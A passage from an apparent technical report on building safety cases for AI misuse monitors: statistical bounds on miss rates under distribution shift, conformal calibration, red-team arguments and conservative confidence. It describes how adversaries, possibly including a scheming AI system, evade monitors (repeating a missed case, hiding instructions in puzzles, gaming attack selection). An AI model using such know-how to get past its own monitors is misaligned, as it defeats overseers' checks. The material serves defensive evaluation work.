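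*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li et al., 2022) derives a bound from the Hellinger distance H, where H² = 1 − Σ√(P(x)Q(x)). The bound works for any classifier and for a plain count of misses, whereas earlier methods required smooth models or smooth measures of error. For a 1% miss rate and H = 0.1, the formula gives 5.7%. Converting H to total variation first would give a weaker bound of 15%, because a Hellinger distance of 0.1 allows a total variation of up to 0.14. But if one in ten harmful cases in use is of a kind absent from the test, H is about 0.23 and the Hellinger bound is 17%, compared with 11% from total variation. A developer who can justify limits on several distances can calculate all the bounds and use the lowest.

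### What a developer would have to know about deployment

Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately estimate total variation (TV) distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Samples can show that the distance is large. If a classifier trying to separate staged harmful transcripts from real ones misclassifies only 5% of each, TV is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the bound is useless. But a classifier's failure to separate them doesn't show that TV is small, because a better classifier might succeed. The developer has to use knowledge of how people and AI systems cause harm to argue that the distance is small.

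Comparing only the monitor's scores makes the distance between the two distributions smaller, because transcripts that differ in irrelevant ways can have the same score. This helps in principle, but for rare harm the developer doesn't know which scores in the deployment logs belong to harmful cases. A developer who knew that could count the misses directly instead of bounding them.

A limit on the density ratio is also hard to check with a small test. Suppose one kind of attack makes up 5% of harmful use. A limit of 20 allows it to make up as little as 0.25% of the validation distribution, and at that rate a test of 300 transcripts would contain no example of it 47% of the time. The developer could not then learn from the test that this kind of attack exists, let alone that its ratio is 20 and not 200.

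Chi-squared is very sensitive to kinds of case that are rare in validation but more common in harmful use. If an attack makes up 5% of harmful use and 0.01% of the validation distribution P, and the rest of harmful use follows P, χ² is about 25 and the bound on the miss rate is 51%. The total variation for the same shift is 0.05, which gives a bound of 6%. Chi-squared suits shifts that make many kinds of case moderately more common, while total variation suits shifts that add a small amount of unfamiliar harm.

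Developers can also combine the two approaches. Suppose that 5% of harmful use may be unlike anything in the test, and that every other case is at most three times as likely in use as in the test. Counting all of that 5% as missed bounds the miss rate at 5% + 3 × 1% = 8%. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) uses a similar additive allowance, which keeps its results valid even where density ratios are infinite. Combining the approaches helps a safety case by splitting one obscure assumption into two that a reviewer can discuss separately.

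Knowing the direction of a shift helps too. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) calculates the worst case when the density ratio must also rise along a known ordering of cases. For example, a developer may be confident that longer transcripts are relatively more common in use than in the test. Suppose the monitor misses 3% of harmful transcripts at every length within the longest fifth of the test and 0.5% of the others, which makes 1% overall. If the ratio can only rise with length, then in the worst case all harmful use falls in the longest fifth, and the miss rate is 3% instead of 20%. The developer would have to defend the direction of the shift and show that transcripts in use are no longer than the longest ones tested.

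Cauchois and colleagues propose using variation within the available data to estimate a plausible amount of shift, and they describe their method as well motivated but heuristic. They also cite image recognition research in which the error rates of published models rose by 50% to 100% on new test sets built for two standard benchmarks using the original procedures. A developer who repeats a test procedure faithfully may therefore still get a noticeable shift.

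All these bounds describe the worst monitor consistent with the given figures. Kramár and colleagues found that two probes with similar miss rates on short attacks had very different miss rates on long ones. A bound that depends only on the measured rate and the distance between distributions has to allow for the worse result, so it is much too high for the better probe. To give that probe more credit, a developer would need evidence about how it handles long prompts.

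### Reweighting the test results

If the density ratio of every test case is known, the developer can estimate the miss rate in use without assuming the worst. Importance weighting counts each test case in proportion to its ratio. With wᵢ for the weight of case i and mᵢ equal to 1 if the monitor missed it, the estimate is

Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose hard cases make up 10% of the test and 91% of harmful use. Each hard case then has a weight of 0.91/0.10 = 9.1, and each easy case has a weight of 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. A test of 300 transcripts has 30 hard cases and 270 easy ones. If the monitor misses three transcripts, the unweighted miss rate is 1% whichever three they are. The weighted estimate is 9.1% if all three are hard and 0.1% if all three are easy.

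If the monitor misses none, the weighted estimate is zero for any weights, which hides how little the test says about the hard cases. The effective sample size gives a rough correction:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 300² / (30 × 9.1² + 270 × 0.1²) ≈ 36.

Replacing 300 with 36 in the formula for a test without misses raises the upper bound from 1% to about 8%. This approximation is slightly optimistic here. The 30 hard transcripts without a miss alone limit the miss rate on hard cases to 9.5%, and since hard cases are 91% of harmful use, the worst overall rate consistent with the results is 8.6%.

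The effective sample size is close to n/(1 + χ²), where n is the number of test cases and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so it shrinks as the divergence grows. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves that this loss is unavoidable in general. Even when the shift is known exactly, the worst-case error in setting a threshold from n examples can't shrink faster than √((1 + χ²)/n). The proof uses a deployment distribution that consists of a single kind of case, which makes up a share 1/(1 + χ²) of the test. Only test cases of that kind carry any information about deployment, and weighting can't increase their number.

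In practice the ratios are unknown, so Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, estimate them by training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. A case that the classifier gives probability p of coming from deployment has weight p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. One of their classifiers sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which would have made the weight infinite, so they clipped all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Clipping makes the calculation stable but also hides the cases that the test represents worst.

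*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that, for a yes-or-no outcome such as a miss, the error in the estimated rate is at most the average absolute error of the density ratios used as weights, taken over the test distribution. An average error of 0.05 could therefore turn a true miss rate of 6% into an estimate of 1%, even though 0.05 is small compared with typical ratios near 1. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) addresses the harder problem of estimating ratios that have no upper limit.

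For a monitor, the classifier would need a sample of harmful cases from deployment. Ordinary traffic is a poor substitute, because a classifier trained to separate staged attacks from ordinary traffic may learn only to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. A developer who had 30 randomly chosen harmful cases from deployment could run the monitor on them directly. If it missed none, the upper bound would be 9.5%, which is lower than all three bounds for a 1% measured rate and needs no assumption about P. Reweighting is therefore most useful when the developer knows the mix of harmful cases in deployment from another source, such as incident reports, but can't run the monitor on the cases themselves. The safety case then has to argue that the mix is accurate, that the test included every important kind of case, and that the miss rate within each kind stays the same.

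### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction instead starts with a target error rate and calculates a threshold that achieves it. For a 1% miss rate with 300 harmful test cases, the developer sorts the cases by score and flags everything that scores at least as high as the third-lowest. If a new harmful case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 3/301, just under 1%. With fewer than 99 harmful test cases, the method can guarantee a 1% miss rate only by flagging everything.

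The guarantee holds for any monitor and any distribution of scores, as long as the test cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A shift between P and Q breaks this condition.

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under covariate shift by giving each score a weight proportional to its density ratio. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for prediction intervals that contained 90% of new measurements. When they resampled the test data to create a shift, the unweighted method covered 82.2%, while the weighted method covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. But the data had only five input variables, and one of the two estimation methods assumed exactly the form of shift that the researchers had created. Transcripts have far more dimensions, and nobody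 knows the form of the shift in advance.

Weighting can also make the target miss rate unattainable. In the example with 30 hard and 270 easy transcripts, a new hard case carries 9.1/(300 + 9.1), or 2.9%, of the total weight. The method must count that share as a possible miss because the new case has no score yet. A 3% target is feasible, but the method can guarantee a 1% target only by flagging every hard case, whatever its score.

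*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption of covariate shift and needs no density ratios. The developer gives each test case a fixed weight in advance, with higher weights for cases that seem more like those in use. For independent cases, the paper's theorem limits the loss of coverage to a weighted average of 2d − d², where d is the total variation distance between the distribution of a test case and that of the new case. If the weights are equal and d is 0.1 for every test case, a target miss rate of 1% yields a guaranteed upper limit of about 20%. This is weaker than the simple total variation bound, but the theorem also covers data that drift over time or depend on one another.

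The weights can help when some test cases are more relevant than others. Suppose half of 300 cases are old, with a distance of 0.3, and half are recent, with a distance of 0.05. Equal weights allow a loss of 30 percentage points. Ignoring the old cases reduces the loss to about 10 points but halves the sample. In an experiment on Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the ordinary method fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while the weighted one stayed near it. They also caution that the guarantee is meaningless if the distances are very large. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same theorem to control other kinds of error besides miscoverage. For all these methods, the safety case has to justify either the density ratios or the claim that the distances are small, as it does for the simpler bounds.

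Conformal guarantees are also averages, so they can hide failures on rare harms. If the developer calibrates on all traffic and aims for 99% correct decisions, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the target, because far fewer than 1% of cases are harmful. Calibrating on harmful cases alone fixes this, but the monitor can still fail on a rare kind of harm. If 1% of harmful cases are very long sessions, a monitor that misses all of them can still have an overall miss rate of 1%. Tibshirani and colleagues recount a proof that no method can give useful predictions while guaranteeing its target rate for practically every individual input under every possible distribution. A safety case that depends on one especially dangerous kind of harm therefore needs enough test cases of that kind to calibrate on it separately.

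The standard theory also assumes that the deployment distribution does not depend on which test data the developer draws. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) contrasts this with feedback, where the later distribution depends on the data already collected. A monitor could cause feedback if its calibration changed which requests the system answered and users then changed what they asked.

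### The joint-error term

Ben-David and colleagues also derived a bound that avoids the problem of estimating total variation. Here the two distributions cover all cases, harmful and harmless, and the error includes false alarms as well as misses. Let H be a family of classifiers, such as all linear probes on one layer of a model. Instead of comparing P and Q on every possible set of cases, the bound compares them only on sets where two members of the family disagree. The resulting distance, d, is never larger than the doubled total variation, and developers can estimate it from unlabelled samples. The bound is

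error under Q ≤ error under P + d/2 + λ,

plus a term for sampling error. The joint-error term, λ, is the lowest total that any one classifier in the family can achieve when its errors under P and under Q are added together.

The bound needs λ to cover cases such as a change in the definition of harm. Suppose the test inputs and the inputs in use have the same distribution, so d is zero, but the test labels and the safety case's definition of harm disagree about 10% of them. Every classifier is wrong about each of those inputs under one definition or the other, so λ is at least 10%. No amount of unlabelled data would reveal this disagreement. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that, in training, making two sets of inputs more alike may not help if no classifier does well on both.

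The sampling term limits the bound's practical use. For linear probes on 4,000 activation values, with a million unlabelled cases from each distribution, that term alone exceeds 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. A family described by ten parameters would bring the term down to about 0.07, still several times the 1% miss rate under discussion. A low overall error also doesn't imply a low miss rate, since when harm is rare, a monitor that never raises an alarm is almost always right but misses every harmful case. A safety case that relied on this bound would have to argue that λ is small and, for rare harm, explain how the overall error limits the miss rate.

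### Why unlabelled traffic is not enough

Developers have vast amounts of unlabelled deployment traffic, but they can't calculate a monitor's accuracy from it without assumptions about how the distribution has shifted. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even perfect knowledge of the labelled test distribution and of the deployment inputs determines an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if it also determines the correct labels for those inputs.

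Suppose half of the transcripts in a test contain code, and that 80% of those with code are harmful, compared with 20% of those without. A crude monitor that flags every transcript with code, and only those, misses 20% of the harmful ones. In deployment, only 30% of transcripts contain code. Under covariate shift, the harm rates with and without code stay the same, so out of 1,000 transcripts the monitor catches 240 harmful ones and misses 140, a miss rate of 37%. Under label shift, 80% of harmful transcripts still contain code, so the miss rate stays at 20%, and code is less common only because fewer transcripts are harmful. The unlabelled traffic is identical in both cases. If neither assumption holds, the miss rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

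Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove related results for training a classifier without labelled deployment cases. They consider three assumptions: that training and deployment inputs have similar distributions, that some classifier in the chosen family does well on both, and that the change between them is a covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions don't guarantee success. They also construct pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the classifier in one task and badly damages it in the other. These theorems concern training a classifier rather than checking a finished monitor, but they undermine any claim that reweighting is a safe default.

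Even under strong assumptions, a developer may need an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed for learning can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They add that most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from deployment, which are usually easy to collect. This helps little when harm is rare, because most deployment traffic contains none.

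Recent work makes the requirements more precise but doesn't remove them. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) studies when a limit on risk can be certified under covariate shift. It constructs two situations that samples can't reliably tell apart unless enough test and deployment cases fall in the same small regions of the input space. Such overlaps would be scarce with a handful of harmful cases in deployment and a few hundred in the test. The 2026 work on doubly anchored optimization instead considers only distributions close to both the test data and a reference built from information about deployment. The reference is exact under covariate shift, but otherwise the developer has to assume a limit on its error, which again requires a transfer argument.

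Some methods nevertheless predict accuracy well on the shifts that researchers have tried. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold on labelled test data so that the share of cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy. They then predict that accuracy in deployment will equal the share of deployment cases above that threshold. On a range of image and language datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if a monitor confidently mistook a new kind of attack for harmless text, those mistakes would raise its predicted accuracy. Garg and colleagues state that their method must fail on some shifts.

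Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, use a detector of unfamiliar inputs to estimate how often a shift occurs, and correct the estimate for the detector's errors. If the detector flags 14% of inputs, catches 90% of shifted ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the corrected share of shifted inputs is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 11%. They then average the system's accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs, weighted by these shares. On five image datasets, the accuracy estimates were typically wrong by between 1 and 10 percentage points. These estimates are clearly better than ones that ignore the shift, but an error of even one point is as large as the whole miss rate that a developer would be trying to confirm.

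## When an adversary chooses the cases

The bounds for natural shift assume that the deployment distribution Q stays the same whichever monitor the developer uses. An adversary who wants to get past the monitor breaks this assumption. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) describes how early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers adapted the filters to these tricks, spammers moved on to new ones. Dalvi and colleagues argue that retraining a classifier as its data drift is not enough, because methods for handling drift let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

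A low average miss rate gives no guarantee here. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful test cases. An adversary who finds one of the missed cases can send it repeatedly, which makes the miss rate in use 100%. If the measured rate were 0.01%, such a case would probably be harder to find, but it would work just as well once found. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about any classifier with even one error that an adversary can find. The earlier bounds don't help when the adversary repeats one case, because the total variation distance between P and Q is close to 1 and the density ratio of that case is enormous.

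The relevant quantity is the worst-case miss rate over the cases that an adversary could produce. Let A be the set of strategies open to an adversary of a given skill, knowledge and effort. Let Qₐ be the distribution of harmful cases that strategy a produces, and let M be, as before, the set of harmful cases that the monitor misses. Then

worst-case miss rate = the maximum of Qₐ(M) over all strategies a in A.

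If beginners know two strategies, which get past the monitor 1% and 4% of the time, the worst-case miss rate for beginners is 4%. If experts know another strategy that works 35% of the time, the rate for experts is 35%, however rarely anyone has used that strategy. For an adversary without limits, the rate is 100% if the monitor misses anything at all. The worst-case miss rate is informative only if the developer specifies whose strategies are in the set A.

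### What evasion costs

Dalvi and colleagues model an adversary limited by the cost of changing its inputs. Suppose a spam filter adds up points for suspicious features, and an email must lose 5 points to get through. Dropping a phrase removes 2 points and costs the spammer $1 in lost sales, changing a link removes 3 points and costs $2, and leaving out the product's name removes 5 points and costs $6. The cheapest way through is to drop the phrase and change the link, for $3. The spammer makes both changes if getting the email through is worth more than $3, and otherwise leaves the email unchanged.

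*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies a similar game, in which one player publishes a classifier and the other then pays to change an input. Its example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Parents who learn of this can buy an attic full of unread books. Suppose the school wants families that already own at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 40 more to secure a place. The school can anticipate this and demand 140 books. Families with 100 will then buy the other 40, while families with 99 would need 41 and so buy none, which means the school still sorts the families correctly.

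A developer can likewise lower a monitor's alarm threshold until it catches harmful requests that attackers have disguised as much as is worthwhile. But harmless users have no reason to disguise their requests, so the lower threshold causes more false alarms. Finding the best classifier can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for simple costs like the price of books, but prove that for general costs no efficient method can reliably come close to the optimum unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a similar assumption, that no efficient method can always find even a local optimum.

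Both games also assume that the designer knows the adversary's costs. Dalvi and colleagues admit that this is unlikely in practice, though they think a rough guess is usually possible. Hardt and colleagues tested their classifier on review spam from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard one even when their cost estimates were well off and there was little gaming. One cost they considered was removing a link to malware, which defeats the purpose of the message. A monitor that relies on features the adversary needs to cause harm should be harder to evade than one that relies on phrasing.

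### Guarantees for a monitor that may abstain

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a classifier can have guarantees against arbitrary cases if it may abstain. Their method first trains a classifier on labelled examples from P. An adversary who knows everything about that classifier then chooses the test cases. Using these cases without their labels, the method searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the test cases. The training examples can't show which is right, so the method abstains wherever the two disagree, then searches for another such classifier. If an adversary sends one missed case a thousand times, the repetition makes the disagreement large enough to find.

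The method guarantees, with high probability, that the abstention rate under P and the error rate under Q add up to at most ε. This bound shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where n is both the number of labelled examples and the number of unlabelled test cases, and d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For linear probes on 4,000 activation values, d is about 4,000, so an ε of 1% would require about 40 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled test cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

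The abstention rate under Q has no such limit. It is limited only by the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, so if the adversary's cases are all unfamiliar, the method may abstain on every one. For a monitor, abstaining means blocking the case or passing it to a human reviewer. An adversary who can't get past such a monitor may still be able to overload the reviewers.

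Monitors often fail to meet the conditions of the guarantee. The correct label for each case must stay the same, and some classifier in the family must label every case correctly. If the best classifier is wrong about 1% of cases, no method can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of √0.01, or 10%. The unlabelled cases must be available before the method answers, which suits a nightly review of transcripts better than a monitor that must stop a reply immediately. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that these unlabelled cases are provably necessary. The guarantee covers the error rate over all cases in use, so it doesn't limit the miss rate when harm is rare.

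In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve, which is within the model's limit but beyond the filter's. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to probes. But it rules out a general proof that a fast external filter will work for every model, so a developer who relies on one needs evidence about the particular model and its likely adversaries.

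### The argument from conservative testing

That evidence usually comes from a red team, a group of testers who try to get harmful cases past the monitor. If they rarely succeed, the developer argues that real adversaries would do no better:

1. The testers are at least as able as the adversary.
2. They know at least as much about the monitor and the system around it.
3. They searched hard enough to find the best strategies open to them.
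4. Their cases are no easier to spot than the adversary's would be.
5. Therefore the adversary's miss rate is no higher than the highest rate the testers achieved.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict what Q will look like. The test cases don't need to resemble real ones, as long as they are at least as hard to catch.

Whether the testers are skilled enough depends on the adversary. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) compare them only with novices, who have little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The hypothetical developer in their example hires testers with a technical record of evading safeguards. These testers seem more skilled than novices, but an expert may publish a way past the safeguards that any novice can then use. Clymer and colleagues therefore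 have the testers continue after release and let them search the internet for attacks and buy them on black markets, as a novice could.

The comparison is much harder when the adversary is the AI system itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) offers no reliable way to show that testers are better than an AI system at subverting safeguards, and leaves open whether they could be better than a sufficiently capable one. It does give reasons why testers may be better for now. They can learn from failed attempts, whereas a failed attempt by the AI system will probably expose it. They can also use search engines, internal security documents and weaker, trusted AI systems, though an agent with web access and permission to read the company's files has some of these advantages too. Barrett and colleagues go further in their review of DeepMind's safety case, arguing from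 experience in safety-critical industries that tests of a black-box model's behaviour can't by themselves give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment.

Testers who know how the monitor works seem to have an advantage over outsiders, but outsiders can catch up. Hardt and colleagues point out that details of a classifier may leak, and that people can often infer them from its decisions. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek developed efficient algorithms that learn enough about a linear classifier to attack it, and demonstrated them on spam data. The usual response is to tell the testers everything about the monitor from the start, so that a later leak gives the adversary nothing the testers lacked. The testers also need whatever tools and information the adversary will have in deployment. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's safety case did not specify which tools and accumulated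 context the deployed system might have.

A search that finds nothing may have been too short. Testers often have weeks, while adversaries may have years and may greatly outnumber them. To compensate, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving testers extra advantages. It also recommends keeping them separate from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. A tester who owns shares in the developer may profit from a quick release. Clymer and colleagues would give testers no shares, pay them for successful attacks and drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. These measures make the search more thorough, but there is no accepted way to calculate how much inside knowledge makes up for a year of an adversary's work.

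Even able, well-informed and persistent testers may produce cases that are easy to spot for reasons unrelated to the harm. Staging can leave traces, such as the hidden formatting tags in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a monitor flags all 300 staged cases, but flags 60 of them only because of such traces. Without the traces, it would have missed 20% of the cases. The developer can remove the traces and run the monitor again, but only if somebody has noticed them.

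### Harsh tests and mild tests

The last of these premises has proved especially hard to defend. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) that one monitor's measured miss rate ran from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the testers produced the test cases. A safety case that needed a miss rate below 5% could pass or fail on that choice alone. Griffin and colleagues conclude that any such figure needs a "legitimacy argument", in effect an argument that results on stand-in cases transfer to deployment, and that how to make a strong one is still an unsolved problem.

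They also describe a dilemma for developers who appeal to conservative testing. If the tests are very harsh, the monitor may do badly, and the developer can dismiss the result as unrealistic. If the tests are milder, the developer will struggle to show that they are conservative. Quirks of staged cases can raise or lower the miss rate, and some are discovered only afterwards.

Agreeing in advance on what counts as a fair test would make bad results harder to dismiss. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* outlines a procedure in which the testers propose an attack, the safeguards' designers may object to it, and a judge decides whether it is fair before anyone runs the test. The procedure had seen little practical use when the paper appeared. It also does less to make good results trustworthy, because both sides may accept a mild test as fair without knowing whether a real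 adversary would do better. Making every test as harsh as possible has a drawback too. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily.

### Claims about a named adversary

Successful attacks are easier to interpret than failed ones. If testers get 20% of harmful cases past the monitor under deployment conditions, the worst-case miss rate against anyone who can copy their attack is at least 20%, allowing for sampling error. If the testers fail, the result supports a claim only about adversaries whose abilities they can plausibly match, so the safety case should name those adversaries.

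ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's draft guidance for Europe's smartcard certification scheme, rates an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, product knowledge and product access it requires. Evaluators give separate points for devising the attack and for repeating it, assuming that the first attacker shares full instructions. For example, an attack that takes three weeks to devise and two days to repeat gets 3 + 4 = 7 points for time. Evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card, so they may estimate how long an attack would take instead of completing it. They must support a rating of more than four months with measurements or analysis, not intuition or a lucky success. EU law also refers to a class of adversary in defining its highest level of assurance. MDIA's *Cybersecurity Act*,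 a summary by Malta's certification authority, describes this class as attackers with significant skills and resources.

Clymer and colleagues estimate how much safeguards reduce the risk from novices by measuring how much the safeguards delay them. Testers record how many harmful requests they get answered over time. The developer uses this record to estimate how long evading the safeguards takes, then adds that to the time the harmful project would take anyway. Suppose a project needs 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If getting 100 answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards then reduce risk to the extent that novices give up before day 60. Safeguards can therefore reduce risk even if every determined attacker eventually gets through, but the estimate depends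 on expert guesses about how long people persist, and Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

The time an attack takes also determines how quickly the developer must respond. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, a technique that defeats all the safeguards becomes public, and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level. A developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore respond in time. If the harm took only a few days to carry out, a one-month response would be too late.

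A claim about novices leaves out experts, states and the AI system itself. Clymer and colleagues fill this gap with a separate claim, based on expert judgement, that the system can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices. A developer can also limit a claim to harm that nobody is trying to hide, such as an agent deleting the wrong files by mistake. The developer can then still use the average miss rate and the bounds for natural shift, provided it can show that the agent is not trying to evade the monitor.

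## Turning doubt about transfer into a number or a grade

Even a careful transfer argument leaves some doubt, because the testers may have overlooked a kind of attack or the staged transcripts may contain signs of staging that nobody has noticed. A safety case has to record this doubt in a form that decision-makers can use. One option is to express it as a probability and calculate its effect on the expected miss rate. Another is to lower the grade of the evidence, as panels that write medical guidelines do. Both options require somebody to judge how good the transfer argument is, and safety engineers disagree about whether using numbers improves that judgement or hides the fact that it is a judgement.

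### The worst belief that fits

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible miss rate, and updates it on the evidence. Few people can defend beliefs that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the miss rate in use is at most 1%. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result.

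The simplest version grew out of the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. Experts could not agree that its protection software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and the regulators eventually accepted a claim of once in 1,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows when such reasoning is valid.

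Applied to a monitor, their argument runs as follows. Let R be the unknown miss rate in use. The assessor has confidence 1 − x that R is at most y, and will say nothing more. The expected value of R is the probability, given these beliefs, that the monitor misses a randomly chosen harmful case. This value is highest if all the probability below y sits exactly at y and the remaining x sits at R = 1, where the monitor misses everything. Therefore

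expected miss rate ≤ (1 − x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy.

If the test supports a miss rate of at most 1% and the assessor has a 10% doubt that this rate transfers, the bound is 0.9% + 10% = 10.9%. Almost all of it comes from the doubt, so more clean tests from the same source would barely lower it, as with the total variation bound. With the supported miss rate still at 1%, the assessor's doubt would have to fall to about 1% for the bound to reach 2%.

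Bishop and colleagues were disappointed by how much confidence their result requires. To use one failure in 1,000 demands as a conservative estimate, someone who believes the rate is no worse than one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that belief. The bound improves quickly once the system has worked without failure on demands that represent real use, but staged tests don't qualify while their resemblance to real use is in doubt.

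If the developer stops every case the monitor flags, and harm is proportional to the number of missed cases, a monitor with a 1% miss rate reduces harm a hundredfold, while one with a 10.9% miss rate reduces it only about ninefold. The 10.9% also applies only to a single case. A failure of transfer would affect many cases at once, so the chance of missing two in a row is higher than 10.9% squared.

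### Capping the loss

The bound assumes that a monitor whose miss rate doesn't transfer is useless. Often that is too pessimistic. If the developer can defend a highest possible miss rate c for that situation, the bound becomes

expected miss rate ≤ (1 − x)·y + x·c.

With c = 25% and the other figures unchanged, this gives 0.9% + 2.5% = 3.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend a formula of the same form for risk in general. It multiplies the risk if the safety argument is right by the confidence in the argument, multiplies the risk if the argument is wrong by the doubt, and adds the two.

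| Doubt about transfer | No cap | Cap of 50% | Cap of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 25.5% | 13.0% |

All these figures assume that y is 1%. A cap of 25% lets the assessor reach 2% with a doubt of about 4% instead of 1%, so defending a cap may be easier than removing the last few points of doubt.

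A developer can justify a cap on a monitor's miss rate by testing each kind of harmful case separately. A formula from Bishop and Povyakalo implies that if the monitor misses none of 12 tests of each kind, its overall miss rate is at most 25% at 95% confidence, whatever the mix of those kinds in deployment. A developer who distinguishes ten kinds of attack would need only 120 tests. But the cap doesn't cover any other kind of attack, and it assumes the tests of each kind are representative of that kind.

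A test weighted towards difficult cases can also cap the failure rate in use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, set out the conditions for such a stress test. The tester increases the share of demand types that cause more failures, but keeps the mix of demands within each type the same as in real use. The failure rate in the test is then at least as high as the rate in use. Salako and colleagues would still allow for some doubt, because the tester may be wrong about which types are difficult.

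A cap must not depend on the assumption in doubt. Suppose the assessor fears that a probe detects formatting tags in the staged transcripts rather than the harm itself. If so, twelve more staged transcripts of each kind, with the same tags, would support the same false conclusion. Such transcripts can justify a cap if the doubt is about the mix of cases, but not if it is about staging. A cap on the average also doesn't help against an adversary who finds one case that the monitor misses and keeps using it.

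The assessor may also doubt the cap. If transfer fails and there is a 20% chance that the 25% cap fails too, the worst-case miss rate averages 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%. The overall bound then rises from 3.4% to 4.9%, still less than half the figure without a cap.

### Where the sampling doubt goes

The 1% figure for 300 clean transcripts is a 95% confidence limit, so the true rate could be higher. Bishop and colleagues distinguish doubt due to limited evidence, which more tests reduce, from doubt about the assumptions, which usually takes expert judgement to assess. A safety case for a monitor has to include both kinds of doubt.

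If the doubts about sampling and transfer are independent, a simple approach is to multiply the two confidences. With 95% confidence from sampling and 90% confidence in transfer, the assessor has 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% confidence that the miss rate in use is at most 1%. The remaining 14.5% doubt gives a bound of about 15.4%.

This is harsher than the evidence requires. It supposes that if the miss rate under the validation distribution P is above 1%, the monitor may miss everything, although such a monitor could not have caught 300 staged cases. The same test also limits the rate under P to 2.3% at 99.9% confidence. An assessor can therefore assign 95% probability to rates up to 1%, 4.9% to rates between 1% and 2.3%, and 0.1% to anything higher. If transfer holds, the expected miss rate is at most

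0.95 × 1% + 0.049 × 2.3% + 0.001 × 100% ≈ 1.2%.

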